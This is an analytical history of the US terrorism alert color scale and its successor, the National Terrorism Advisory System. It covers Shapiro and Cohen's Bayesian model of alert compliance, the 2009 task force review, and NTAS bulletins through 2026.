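The national level was yellow 97 percent of the time. It changed ten times in the first 668 days and never in the remaining 2,664. Green and blue were never used. Counting both national and sector alerts, airlines were at orange for more than half the time the scale was in use.

Critics had first faulted the administration for moving the scale up and down too much, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror alert tests America's resolve* noted during the December 2003 alert. Keeping the level fixed answered that criticism but left the scale open to another, that a level that never changes tells people nothing new.

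The national level did rarely change, as critics said, but the criticism needs some qualification. The threat may have stayed roughly constant, and officials who doubted their evidence were right not to change the color for show. Mayors and governors had also asked for sector alerts. The problem was with the lower levels. Officials had made a return to green depend on defeating terrorist networks, and the chronology shows no sign that they ever tried blue, so yellow covered both quiet years and worrying months. The long airline alert had the same weakness, because orange was supposed to mark unusual danger but after four years described ordinary air travel.

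According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2006 bill in Congress would have limited every warning to the region or industry believed to be at risk and required DHS to include information on the threat and on protective measures. An earlier bill would have barred the department from relying on colors alone, but neither became law.

Evidence of falling trust among state and local officials is mostly anecdotal but consistent. In December 2003 the Gilmore Commission, a panel that advised Congress on terrorism, called the scale "largely marginalized." A survey for its report found that 60 to 80 percent of state and local organizations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of a threat. New Jersey's leaders had once threatened to close the state's borders in a red alert, but the state's security report for 2004–05 mentions the scale only once, in passing. Shapiro and Cohen report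 that nobody they interviewed for their article believed the scale had been effective. Many of those people spoke anonymously, and satisfied officials probably had less reason to talk.

### Shapiro and Cohen's model

*Color Bind* contains a small formal model of why officials and companies would stop responding to alerts. Compliance is voluntary, so an alert works only if it changes what the recipient believes. Shapiro and Cohen break the decision to comply into three steps.

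1. The recipient estimates the chance of an attack somewhere, given that there is an alert. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this the chance of an attack before the alert, times the chance that the government would issue an alert before a real attack, divided by the overall chance of an alert. Alerts come either before attacks or as false alarms, so the overall chance is the sum of the two.
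2. The recipient divides the result by the number of targets that the alert covers, which gives the chance of being the one hit.
3. The recipient multiplies that chance by the loss an attack would cause, and pays for protection only if the result exceeds its cost.

The first step produces what statisticians call a posterior belief. Shapiro and Cohen note that their use of Bayes' rule is unusual because it uses people's beliefs about the government's record instead of an objective frequency. A city that overestimates the number of false alarms will respond as though the overestimate were true. In the second step, they describe the divisor as the number of other targets, but in a footnote they allow any function that does not fall as targets are added. Dividing by the number of all targets is the simplest choice if each is equally likely to be hit.

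Trust in the warnings therefore raises the answer to the first step, and narrower alerts raise the answer to the second. Trust tends to wear away, because each alert that passes without an attack or an arrest makes the next one look more like a false alarm.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Shapiro and Cohen. Suppose that an alert covers 50 office buildings and that the owner of one of them holds the following beliefs at the launch of the scale:

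- The chance of an attack on one of the buildings in any month is 1 percent.
- The government would issue an alert before 80 percent of attacks.
- In a month with no attack coming, it would issue an alert 5 percent of the time.

An attack would cost the owner $10 million, and extra guards for the length of an alert cost $15,000.

In 10,000 such months, an attack would be coming in 100, and the government would issue an alert in 80 of those. It would also issue 495 false alarms in the other 9,900. Of the 575 alerts, 80 would be real, so an alert means a 13.9 percent chance of an attack. With 50 buildings, the chance for each is about 0.28 percent. Protection is worth that fraction of $10 million, or about $27,800, so the owner hires the guards.

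The owner's belief about false alarms then changes with experience. A Beta distribution can represent this belief, and it works like a tally of past cases. The owner starts with Beta(1,19), which stands for one month with a false alarm and 19 without, a rate of 5 percent. In the 22 months from the launch of the scale to January 2004, the country had five national alerts and no attack that the owner could connect with them. Adding five false alarms and 17 quiet months brings the tally to 6 and 36, which raises the believed rate to 6 in 42, or 14 percent.

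| Situation | Believed false-alarm rate | Buildings covered | Chance of an attack, given an alert | Worth of protection | Hire guards for $15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5% | 50 | 13.9% | $27,800 | Yes |
| After five quiet alerts | 14% | 50 | 5.4% | $10,700 | No |
| Same history, narrower alert | 14% | 10 | 5.4% | $53,500 | Yes |

The owner gives up after the third alert, in the spring of 2003, when the believed rate passes about 10 percent. Neither the owner's building nor the terrorists have changed. An alert that covers only ten buildings gets the owner to start again, even though the owner trusts the government no more than before.

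False alarms also matter more in this example than missed attacks. Even if the owner came to believe that the government would warn before every attack, rather than four in five, protection would be worth only about $13,200 after five quiet alerts. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a game-theoretic model of people deciding whether to obey an evacuation order. It suggests that detecting threats more accurately can prevent large losses from the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

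### Testing the model against the record

The example fits cities such as Phoenix, which responded strongly to the first orange alert and less to later ones, but it fits the years after 2004 less well. Quiet months without an alert count in the government's favor, so the owner's estimate of the false-alarm rate should have fallen steadily once the national level stopped changing. By April 2011 the tally would stand at 6 and 123, a rate under 5 percent, and the owner would have valued a new national alert slightly more than the first.

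Ridge relied on the same reasoning in December 2003. When a television interviewer asked whether the public had become nonchalant about alerts, he replied that six months had passed since the last change and that he was not worried about "threat fatigue," according to The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper. But the government task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 reported that confidence did not recover during the much longer silence that followed. People may forget a scale that never changes rather than regain trust in it. They may also have judged it on things outside the model, such as suspected political motives or the permanent orange level at airports.

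A second difficulty is that an alert followed by no attack may have prevented one. Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel at Georgetown University, argues that people who accuse the government of crying wolf when nothing happens after a holiday weekend warning damage national security, since the warning may have led to measures that stopped an attack. In the worked example, an owner who thinks that three of the five alerts scared attackers off would count only two as false alarms. Protection would then be worth about $19,000, and the owner would keep the guards. If the owner credited only two alerts with scaring attackers off, protection would be worth a little under $15,000, just too little to keep the guards.

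It is a lot to ask the owner to believe that the alerts stopped three attacks in 22 months, with no arrest or captured plan as evidence. Shapiro and Cohen call this the fundamental paradox of terrorism alerts. An alert that prevents an attack erodes trust unless officials can prove that it did, and officials have a reason to claim success either way. Maxwell may be right about particular warnings, but his argument can excuse every alert that no attack follows, including mistaken ones.

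Terrorists can exploit this problem too. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who warns a decision maker about an enemy able to choose when to strike. The enemy can delay an attack to make the expert look unreliable. Yet the expert and the decision maker can end up better off than if the enemy could not plan, because an expert who fears looking unreliable is less tempted to exaggerate.

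Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, model warnings as a repeated game between a terrorist and the government. They find that the prospect of false alarms can lead to either long periods of warning or more attacks at lower warning levels, even when the government is competent and has no political motive. The airline alert looks like one of these long periods. Their result weakens the inference that only carelessness could explain why DHS left the alert in place for more than four years, though it does not show that DHS was right to do so.

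They also recommend separating public warnings from decisions about where to send guards. *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (Pinker, 2007) had earlier explained the different strengths of the two tools. A warning costs little but becomes less effective with each false alarm. Guards can stop an attack directly, but they are expensive and the government needs to know where to put them. The color scale tied the two together, so DHS could not alert the public without also asking thousands of cities to pay overtime.

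The greatest problem with narrow alerts is that attackers can switch targets. Shapiro and Cohen cite the cell that bombed Bali in October 2002, which first planned to attack the US embassy in Jakarta but turned to easier targets after finding it well guarded. After airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s, terrorists shifted from hijacking toward kidnapping. In the worked example, an alert for ten buildings persuades their owners to hire guards and implies that the other 40 owners can relax. An attacker who notices the guards can choose one of the 40 easier targets instead. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the chance of being hit as fixed, whatever protection the targets buy.

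Protecting a target can help even if terrorists attack elsewhere. Moving an attack from a chemical plant to a less dangerous target would save lives, and a delay gives the police more time to find the cell. Still, Shapiro and Cohen conclude that it is better to motivate people through trust than through specific information, which can also expose intelligence sources. Narrow alerts are harder to substitute for trust than their formula suggests, because terrorists can respond by switching targets or waiting.

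The model also overstates the value of protection because it compares the cost of guards with the whole expected loss, as though guards always prevented an attack. If they stopped only half of attacks, they would be worth about $13,900 at the launch of the scale, and the owner in the example would never have hired them. The owner also counts only their own losses. If the same attack would cost the public $100 million, protecting the building after five quiet alerts would be worth about $107,000 to society but only $10,700 to the owner, who has to pay for it. Better warnings cannot close that gap, though subsidies or regulation might.

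### Pre-negotiated measures and procedural fairness

Shapiro and Cohen wanted an alert system that people would obey without seeing the evidence behind it. They drew on research on procedural fairness, which finds that people who cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to comply if they think its decisions follow a fair process. Anyone could judge whether DHS had followed a known procedure, even though almost nobody outside the federal government could judge the intelligence behind an alert.

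They proposed that DHS negotiate a list of protective measures with states, cities and companies in advance. A color alone would call only for cheap steps that are useful in any emergency, such as updating telephone lists. The Homeland Security Council could then add measures for a particular region, such as escorts for some shipments of hazardous materials or twice as many guards at designated plants. The parties would also agree on the kind of intelligence needed to justify each measure, with stronger evidence required for measures that disrupted business more. A mayor asked to take an expensive measure could then infer that the evidence was strong without seeing it.

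Negotiation would also expose bad assumptions before they mattered. Shapiro and Cohen learned from observers of the national exercises that one state planned to guard its bankruptcy courts in a red alert, because it expected foreclosures to rise and angry farmers to attack the courts. Another wanted to protect a remote rail junction that carried 90 percent of the state's cattle. One major city planned to evacuate into a neighboring state after a radiological attack but had not told that state, whose own plan for red included closing the highways. These plans may have made sense locally, but they were probably not what the council had in mind when it raised the level.

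Shapiro and Cohen acknowledge that the plan resembles the failed 2002 plan. They blame the earlier failure partly on local governments having to do all the work and receiving nothing for it. DHS had also asked local governments what they would do at each level without explaining how it would choose the level, and had left industry out. As a remedy, Shapiro and Cohen proposed starting with the 46 urban areas that the government considered most threatened and making participation a condition of federal security grants.

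This plan is better than the original, mainly because of its agreed standards of evidence. They would have required Chertoff to say in July 2005 which standard an attack in London met. However, the support for procedural fairness comes mostly from studies of how individuals respond to the law and to organizations. A city council that has to find money for overtime may care more about the bill than about a fair process, and Shapiro and Cohen offer no case of a government that won cooperation with alerts in this way. They also concede that the negotiations would be costly and that the scale's poor reputation would make political support for them hard to find.

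Their proposal has detailed rules for starting protective measures but none for stopping them. When the article appeared in fall 2007, airlines had been at orange for about a year, and they stayed there for more than three more years. The 2009 task force addressed this omission by proposing that a raised level fall automatically unless officials justified keeping it.

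## The 2009 review and the replacement of the color scale, 2009–2011

Janet Napolitano, President Barack Obama's first secretary of homeland security, ordered a review of the color scale in July 2009. The national level had been yellow for five and a half years, and airlines had been at orange for almost three. She appointed a task force and gave it 60 days. Hudson's *Terror alert system getting overhaul* reports that its members could suggest improvements to the scale or recommend abolishing it.

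### The task force

The co-chairs were William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, and Frances Townsend, who had been Bush's homeland security adviser. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) lists 17 other members, including the governors of Washington and South Dakota, the mayors of Atlanta and Miami, San Francisco's police chief, the president of the Navajo Nation and the founder of a group formed after the September 11 attacks. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, who had wanted to drop the public colors since 2004, was also a member. The task force heard from Ridge and Chertoff, and DHS invited the public to e-mail comments.

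Townsend was an awkward choice because she had suggested the sentence praising Bush in the August 2004 alert and had taken part in the October 2004 debate that Ridge described in his memoir, published two weeks before the task force's report. None of the report's six main themes concerns political timing, although one calls for a protocol for consulting the White House.

The council, a panel of outside advisers to DHS, approved the report unanimously on September 15. Townsend told its members that the task force was offering suggestions for reform and not a definitive alternative to the scale.

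### Two audiences

The task force thought the scale served institutions, meaning governments, emergency services and companies, much better than it served the public. In its report's main themes, which the blog Security Debrief reprinted, it said the scale worked "reasonably well" for institutions, especially after alerts became narrower. It called the scale's ability to give the public useful and credible information "poor." It said the public was at best indifferent to the scale, and at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence."

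These were judgments rather than measurements, and Webster said the members had based them on their own experience and on outside experts. They thought institutions had fared better than GAO's audit or the national exercises suggest. GAO studied the alerts of 2003, and DHS had since improved its targeting, so both the members and GAO could be right. But several members led governments or police forces that had written plans for the scale, and DHS had not raised any level since 2006, so there had been no recent test of those plans.

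An exchange at the council's meeting showed how poorly the scale informed people. Harold Schaitberger, the head of the firefighters' union and a member of the council, said that unless he was wrong, New York, Washington and probably most big cities had been at orange since September 11. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow and only aviation was at orange. Schaitberger was right about New York, but even as one of the department's own advisers, he was unsure of the current alert levels.

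Half the task force's members thought the colors were clear and powerful enough to keep as one element of an alert. The other half thought the scale had lost so much credibility that DHS should abandon it. Townsend described the disagreement more broadly, as one over whether to keep "a color or other gradated system" at all. All the members agreed that the colors needed substantial reform if they stayed.

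### The proposed repairs

The task force proposed cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the lowest. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* reports that the other two might be "elevated," in orange, and "high alert," in red. Guarded would replace yellow as the label for an ordinary day, but the more important proposal was a "bias against" keeping the nation, a region or an industry above guarded without specific, ongoing threat information.

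Broad alerts had cost money and made people skeptical, so the task force wanted DHS to raise the level only for the places and industries under threat. It also preferred formal, targeted changes of level to broad verbal warnings. Ashcroft's statement of May 2004 was one such warning.

The next two proposals addressed the complaint that the colors gave people no useful information. Each alert would describe the type of threat, the credibility of the source and the government's response, and would list steps for the public to take.

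Officials would also report to the public after an alert, explaining what had happened to the threat and whether the country could return to guarded. These reports would not always have shown whether an alert had been a false alarm or had prevented an attack, since officials might not know or might be unable to say. But they would have given officials a regular occasion to admit mistaken alerts, which could have made their claims of success more believable.

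Finally, the task force wanted written criteria for issuing and changing alerts, protocols for applying them, and a dedicated staff. It said officials had relied on "ad hoc practices" since 2002.

Much of what the task force recommended was already law. A section of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, enacted in August 2007, requires the secretary to establish criteria for issuing and revoking warnings and a method for applying them. It also requires specific advice on protective measures, limits each warning to a region or industry whenever possible, and forbids using colors as the only way of describing a threat. Webster told the council that the recommendations were consistent with this law. Two years after the law was enacted, the task force still thought that DHS needed to establish the criteria. Its main additions to the law's requirements were the lower baseline, the report afterwards and a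 time limit.

### Why raising the level was easier than lowering it

The task force thought a central flaw of the scale was that the level went up more easily than it came down. "The escalators need to run both ways," it wrote in its report. The report describes lowering the level as institutionally difficult for DHS, and there are at least three likely reasons.

The level was easier to raise than to lower for three reasons. First, a new report of a threat gives officials an occasion to meet and raise the level, but they get no report when a threat has gone away. Second, if officials lowered the level and terrorists struck soon after, everyone would know whom to blame, whereas the burden of staying at orange too long fell mostly on cities, companies and travelers. *Millions fail to notice Janet Napolitano's end to terror alert color codes* (2011), a Los Angeles Times column, asked who in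 a bureaucracy would take responsibility for giving the all-clear. Third, a raised level had no expiry date, so it stayed up until officials decided to lower it.

To address the third problem, the task force proposed a "forcing mechanism" that would return a raised level to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Webster told Schaitberger that the burden would fall on those who wanted to keep the higher level. The rule would have eased the second problem too, because an official who let an alert lapse could point to it.

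The rule would have made little difference to past national alerts. Two of the five lasted less than 15 days, and the other three would each have needed one renewal. The 2004 alert for financial firms would have needed six renewals, and the airline alert would have needed about 114 by the time the scale ended.

Even with a rule, officials might have found a reason to renew the airline alert every time. But Townsend told the council that the secretary should explain to the public the basis for any extension. Doing that more than a hundred times would have been hard without either producing new evidence or admitting that orange had become the normal level for flying.

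### What DHS chose

DHS took 16 months to act on the report. Security Magazine's *Homeland Security May End Color Coded Alert System* (December 2010) reported that the department was recommending an end to the colors and that other agencies and the White House were reviewing the plan. A writer on Security Debrief complained that 18 months had passed since DHS announced a 60-day review.

Napolitano announced the decision on January 27, 2011, in a speech at George Washington University. *Napolitano announces end of color coded U.S. security alerts* records her objection that color announcements "too often" came with little practical information. She called the replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), largely the work of the task force. This gave the task force too much credit, since half its members had wanted to keep the colors and its report had proposed three levels rather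 than none.

Under NTAS, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues an alert only when it has credible information about a threat. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011) defines two kinds of alert. An elevated alert warns of a credible threat when DHS has no specific information about its timing or location. An imminent alert warns of a credible, specific and impending threat. The guide includes a sample alert with spaces for a summary, details of the threat, the areas affected, the duration, and advice on how to prepare and how to help the authorities.

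The table compares the design with the task force's proposals.

| Task force proposal, 2009 | DHS design, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Three levels, with or without colors | No colors and no scale; two kinds of alert |
| "Guarded" as the baseline | No baseline; nothing in force between alerts |
| Target the region or industry under threat | Alerts can name a region, type of transport or industry, or go only to police or companies |
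| Describe the threat, the credibility of the source and the government's response | Written summary covering the threat and the response, as far as DHS can publish them |
| Give the public steps to take | Recommended steps for individuals, communities, businesses and governments |
| Return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justifies more | Expiry date on every alert, with extensions possible |
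| Report to the public afterwards | Notice when DHS cancels an alert, but no required explanation |
| Written criteria, protocols and dedicated staff | Two published definitions; decision by the secretary in coordination with other agencies |

The biggest departure was that DHS removed the standing level altogether, although the task force had wanted a calmer baseline. This meant that the level could no longer stay at yellow for seven years, but the absence of an alert is ambiguous. It can mean that DHS knows of no credible threat, or that it has warned only the police. The Washington Times (2011) quotes Napolitano's promise of fuller, classified warnings for state and local police that DHS would not give to the media. The writer on Security Debrief had suggested keeping a baseline without a color. DHS would publish a written report on the ordinary level of threat at least once a year, and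 add bulletins that expired after a week unless renewed.

The expiry rule is close to the task force's proposal and may be slightly stricter. The guide gives no standard duration, but Napolitano told reporters that alerts would expire after two weeks unless refreshed. She said on television that this would end the "business of cascading alerts" (Laing, 2011, *DHS announces new terror alert system*). The guide allows an extension if new information becomes available or the threat evolves. Under the task force's test, a credible threat would have justified an extension even if it had not changed.

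The two definitions also improve on HSPD-3's adjectives. They are brief, but the step from elevated to imminent depends on whether officials have specific information about an impending attack, which another official with the same evidence could check. "Elevated" was a poor choice of word because it had been the label for yellow for nine years. A commenter on Napolitano's blog post predicted that the country would now stay permanently at elevated, the lower of the two levels.

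Two months earlier, *The Current Threat Level* (Carafano and Zuckerman 2010) had proposed a similar two-tier system with the same two words, modeled on the weather service's warnings. Its cost argument was weaker than its design because it relied on the estimate of $1 billion a week that GAO had found inadequate. The paper also suggested merging terrorism warnings with those for other hazards, an idea the task force had opposed and DHS did not adopt.

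An elevated alert could still be as vague as the national alerts of 2002 and 2003, because DHS could issue one without knowing where or when an attack might come. Daniel Kaniewski, a former White House official, told The Washington Times that the underlying problem was deciding how much to tell the public. The more detail officials published about a plot, the more they risked interfering with the effort to stop it. He still thought the change was a step in the right direction.

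The 2011 announcements gave less attention to procedure. Buckner reported for Federal News Radio that a committee including members of the intelligence agencies would back the alerts. More than three years later, Brush, the DHS official who coordinated NTAS, was still recommending in the thesis *Silent Warning* (2014) that the department renew the charter of its Counterterrorism Advisory Board or find another formal basis for the board's authority over alerts.

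### The case for keeping levels

The best argument for the scale was the planning it prompted. Thousands of state and local agencies, police forces, fire departments and companies had worked out, with DHS or by themselves, what they would do at each level. The task force called this detailed planning of protective measures a "significant success" of the system and believed it had made a major contribution to the country's readiness.

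The argument has some merit, because levels let a police department decide in advance which officers will work longer shifts and who will pay for them. A written notice may describe the threat better, but each recipient then has to decide quickly how to respond.

But the task force did not show that the plans were good. The national exercises and the local plans that Shapiro and Cohen heard about suggest that some were not. The plans also did not require a public color. The task force thought the scale served institutions reasonably well. DHS could have kept levels for them and used written notices for the public.

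The Coast Guard did roughly this. Its regulations had linked the three levels of its MARSEC scale to the colors. Professional Mariner's *NTAS and Maritime Security Levels* describes a message Coast Guard headquarters sent on April 25, 2011. In it, headquarters kept the three levels and said the service's commandant would adjust them, if appropriate, when DHS issued an alert. Owners could correct the references in their security plans by hand.

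Cities with plans for the orange level had no such replacement. They could rewrite their plans around elevated and imminent alerts, but an elevated alert might concern shopping malls or aircraft, which would need different measures. So cities would have to decide much of their response after reading the alert.

### The last day of the color scale

Sources differ on when the scale ended. *Color-coded terror warnings to be gone by April 27* (Sullivan, 2011), an Associated Press report from the day before Napolitano's speech, gives a deadline of April 27, which is 90 days after the speech and matches the length of the transition period. A CNN chronology published by GantNews gives April 25 as the last day.

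NTAS replaced the color scale on April 26, 2011, so April 25 was the scale's last full day. Napolitano (2011) wrote on the DHS blog, in *The New National Terrorism Advisory System*, that the new system would be "fully implemented on April 26," and the Coast Guard's message gave the same date. In a notice quoted in beSpacific's *The National Terrorism Advisory System replaces the color codes* (2011), DHS stated that the old scale would remain in effect until the transition ended.

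The old system stayed in maritime regulations for another two years. The Coast Guard's *Navigation and Navigable Waters; Technical, Organizational, and Conforming Amendments* (2013) removed it on July 1, 2013, and misnamed it the "Homeland Security Alignment System."

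## The successor system and other countries' published levels, 2011–2026

NTAS had no level at which the country could get stuck, but DHS published nothing under it for more than four years. Federal News Network's *DHS rethinks the terror alert system it never used* noted that the system's Twitter account had 23,500 followers but had never tweeted. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*, a fact sheet from December 2015, confirms that the department had assessed threats throughout those years but had "never issued an Alert," because no threat had reached the required level.

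Terrorists had struck the United States several times in that period, including at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. On December 2, 2015, a married couple who supported the Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Five days later Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, said DHS had never used the alert system because its trigger had "a pretty high bar" (FedScoop's *DHS will update terror alert system, to lower bar on warnings*).

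### A higher bar than the definition

Under the published criteria, an elevated alert did not require a known time or place. Yet Associated Press' *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category To Terror Alert System* (2015) reports that officials had considered an alert earlier that year and decided that they did not have enough specific information. The fact sheet contains the same contradiction, since it defines elevated alerts as general but reserves both kinds of alert for a "credible, specific" threat. Officials might have meant specific about something else, such as the type of weapon, but the fact sheet does not explain this.

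Reluctance to warn the public probably mattered as much as the wording. *13 years later still*, an article from about 2014, describes an exercise simulating a plot against the US financial sector. Caryn Wagner, who chaired the homeland security committee of the alliance involved, said participants were "uniformly negative" about telling the public. She asked whether NTAS was so narrowly drawn that nobody would ever use it. When officials can warn a few banks privately, a public alert adds the risks of alarm and embarrassment and may tip off the plotters. Publishing nothing was the easiest course under NTAS, whereas officials using the color scale had found it easier to raise the level than to lower it.

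Johnson's second objection applied even to a generous reading of the rules. He said that people inspired by foreign groups might remain "below our radar" and act at a moment's notice (MPR News' *U.S. will launch new 'National Alert System' for terrorist threats* (2015)). An alert that depends on a credible threat cannot warn about attackers the authorities have not noticed. He wanted an "intermediate level" to tell the public about that kind of danger.

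### The bulletin

On December 16, 2015, DHS added a third product, the bulletin, below the two kinds of alert. According to the fact sheet, a bulletin describes "broader or more general trends" in terrorism when circumstances do not justify an alert. It summarizes the issue, outlines what the government is doing and recommends ways for the public to help. Bulletins in effect brought back the general warnings of 2001 and 2003, but in writing and with an expiry date.

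DHS issued about 20 bulletins in the next ten years. The table gives a selection.

| Issued | Expiry date | Occasion or main subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 16, 2015 | Mid-June 2016 | Attackers inspired by foreign groups, after San Bernardino |
| November 9, 2017 | May 9, 2018 | The "continuing terror threat" |
| January 4, 2020 | January 18, 2020 | The US killing of an Iranian military commander |
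| January 27, 2021 | April 30, 2021 | Domestic extremists, after the riot at the US Capitol |
| June 2022 | November 30, 2022 | High-profile events that extremists might exploit |
| May 2023 | Late November 2023 | The 2024 election campaign, and legislative and court decisions |
| June 22, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | The conflict with Iran |

A bulletin was in force for nearly all of the period from December 2015 to early 2020, and again from January 2021 to November 2023. Bulletins had expiry dates, but DHS often replaced them around the time they expired. It issued the bulletin of May 9, 2018, on the day the previous one was due to expire, and Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* describes it as an extension. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, called another reissue under Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen the "seventh iteration"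 of the same bulletin on homegrown terrorism. McDonald (2021), writing for a police union, reported that a new bulletin in November 2021 replaced one that had a day left to run. In May 2023, Government Technology's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* remarked on how regularly DHS issued them.

DHS also reused much of its language. In its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2017), the department called an "informed, vigilant and engaged public" one of its greatest assets, and American Security Today's *DHS New NTAS Bulletin* quotes almost the same line from a later reissue. From 2021 the standard phrase was "heightened threat environment," which DHS used in January and November 2021, in June and November 2022 and again in June 2025. DHS gave no baseline, so readers could not tell what the threat was being compared with. Officials applied the phrase to nearly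 three years without a break, and it became much like the yellow level on the old color scale.

Several of the bulletins also reported no specific threat or plot. *DHS Releases NTAS Bulletin* (2020), a notice from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, had the words "no specific, credible threat" at the top. In January 2021, three weeks after the Capitol riot, DHS (2021) wrote that it had no information about "a specific, credible plot" but expected the danger to persist for weeks.

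The bulletins still improved on the colors in two ways. They cost very little, because DHS did not ask cities to put officers on overtime when it renewed one. Their text could also describe a change in the kind of threat, which a color could not. Up to 2020 they were mainly about people drawn to foreign terrorist groups, but the January 2021 bulletin was about Americans angry at "the exercise of governmental authority and the presidential transition."

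The run of bulletins ended when the one issued in May 2023 expired that November. The war between Israel and Hamas had begun in October, and OODA Loop's *Summary of Terrorism Threat to the United States (May 2023- November 2023)* (2023) assumed that the next bulletin would cover it. DHS did not publish another for 19 months. The most likely explanation is that the department had come to rely on its annual Homeland Threat Assessment to describe the general danger. That was sensible, since a yearly report suits slow trends better than a warning renewed every six months. During the gap, on January 1, 2025, a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people.

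### The Iran bulletin of June 2025

The next bulletin came on June 22, 2025, just after US aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) is one of the better examples of the form. It fits on about a page and makes several separate judgments:

- Low-level cyberattacks by pro-Iranian activists were likely, and hackers tied to the Iranian government might attack US networks.
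- Iran had a long-standing aim of targeting US officials whom it blamed for the commander's death in 2020.
- Extremists in the United States would be more likely to turn to violence if Iran's leaders issued a religious ruling that called for it.
- The conflict could prompt attacks on people or places seen as Jewish, pro-Israel or linked to the US government.

The item about a religious ruling named an event that anyone could watch for and explained how it would change the danger, which nothing in the color scale had done. The advice to the public was weaker. DHS told people to listen to local authorities and report threats, and pointed to its guidance on securing computer networks. The department also said there were "no specific credible threats against the homeland," according to Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict*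 (2025).

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called it irresponsible to issue a terrorism alert "without any context." In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland* (2025), he blamed the increased danger on President Donald Trump's actions in the Middle East. The criticism was partisan, but DHS had named the conflict as the cause. Like many journalists, Thompson called the bulletin an "alert," but DHS appears never to have issued an alert of either kind from 2011 to the end of 2026.

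The bulletin expired on September 22, 2025, and DHS did not renew it. The expiry rule worked as the 2009 task force intended, since a warning tied to a particular event ended on a date fixed in advance and nobody had to take responsibility for an all-clear.

### Silence during the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran. DHS had published a bulletin promptly after the June 2025 strikes, but this time it published none. On March 1, in HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), Charles Sowell, a security consultant and former intelligence official, asked why. According to a notice on the NTAS website, the site was last updated on February 17 and was not being actively managed because Congress had not renewed the department's funding.

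The funding lapse explains little. Sowell thought threat warnings were too essential to stop during a partial shutdown. Javed Ali, a former DHS and FBI official, said in Salon's *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks* that the department's intelligence office should still have been fully operational, and that he had a hard time believing the shutdown was the reason. Other agencies were still sending warnings. By March 5, the Environmental Protection Agency had urged water utilities to strengthen their defenses against Iranian hackers, according to *Cyber threats expected on water systems* (2026), a notice from the utilities' association, AWWA.

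A different explanation emerged within a week. *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (Jao, Hesson and Bose, Reuters, March 7, 2026) cited an unnamed administration official who said the White House had held back a bulletin on the heightened threat, at least temporarily. The DHS intelligence office had drafted it, and DHS, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center were to issue it jointly. The official said the draft offered too little insight and was badly written. DHS called White House review normal procedure.

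This document was meant for state and local police, who regularly receive such documents and do not usually publish them. It was not an NTAS bulletin, but both kinds of document are called "bulletins", which accounts for most of the conflict between press reports that month. Talcott's *'A lack of consistency'* (2026), in Semafor, reported that the administration had issued bulletins about lone attackers and cyberattacks, while The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) said the department had gone silent. Both accounts can be true, because the police were receiving some warnings while the public had no NTAS notice.

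Talcott also found disagreement inside the administration. One person close to the White House called the muted response to a shooting in Texas a strategy, because officials "don't want to freak out the American people." Another official said some colleagues did not want to cause unjustified panic while the police were working. A third said the draft identified no specific threat to the general public. The White House spokeswoman said "nothing was blocked." The evidence that anyone suppressed a warning for political reasons is thin, because it rests on anonymous officials and their explanations include a badly written draft, a routine review and a fear of causing alarm.

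Attacks occurred while officials were arguing. *US faces elevated terrorism threats against backdrop of Iran war* (Tucker and Richer, 2026) lists three in one week of March: two men took homemade bombs to a protest in New York, a man rammed a vehicle into a Michigan synagogue, and a gunman opened fire in Virginia. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official quoted by The Independent, called the silence "baffling". DHS had not published its annual threat assessment since 2024, so that was no substitute for a notice. In a Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent of voters thought a terrorist attack in response to the war was likely, so the lack of a notice had not kept the public calm.

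In a letter of April 29, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that DHS had not issued an NTAS bulletin "in nearly a year," which is the clearest evidence that none followed in the war's first two months. They also counted at least four violent extremist attacks since the war began. Bloomberg Government's *Top Democrats Cite Iran in Push for Homeland Terrorism Hearing* (2026) noted that the funding lapse was by then entering its third month. In a second letter, on September 1, the committee's Democrats (2026) wrote that the DHS intelligence office had lost nearly half its staff under Trump. The letters come from the president's opponents, but the claim about the bulletins is easy to check and fits the press accounts from March.

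DHS does not appear to have issued an NTAS notice between then and early December 2026 either. The public learned of warnings from reporters. On September 10, ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a bulletin the network had seen about the risk that the 25th anniversary of the attacks might inspire extremists. A DHS spokesperson spoke that day of "a heightened and increasingly complex terrorism threat environment," nearly the same wording as in the old bulletins. In November, DHS, the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration sent airlines a joint advisory about al-Qaeda's calls for attacks on aircraft, which CNN made public.

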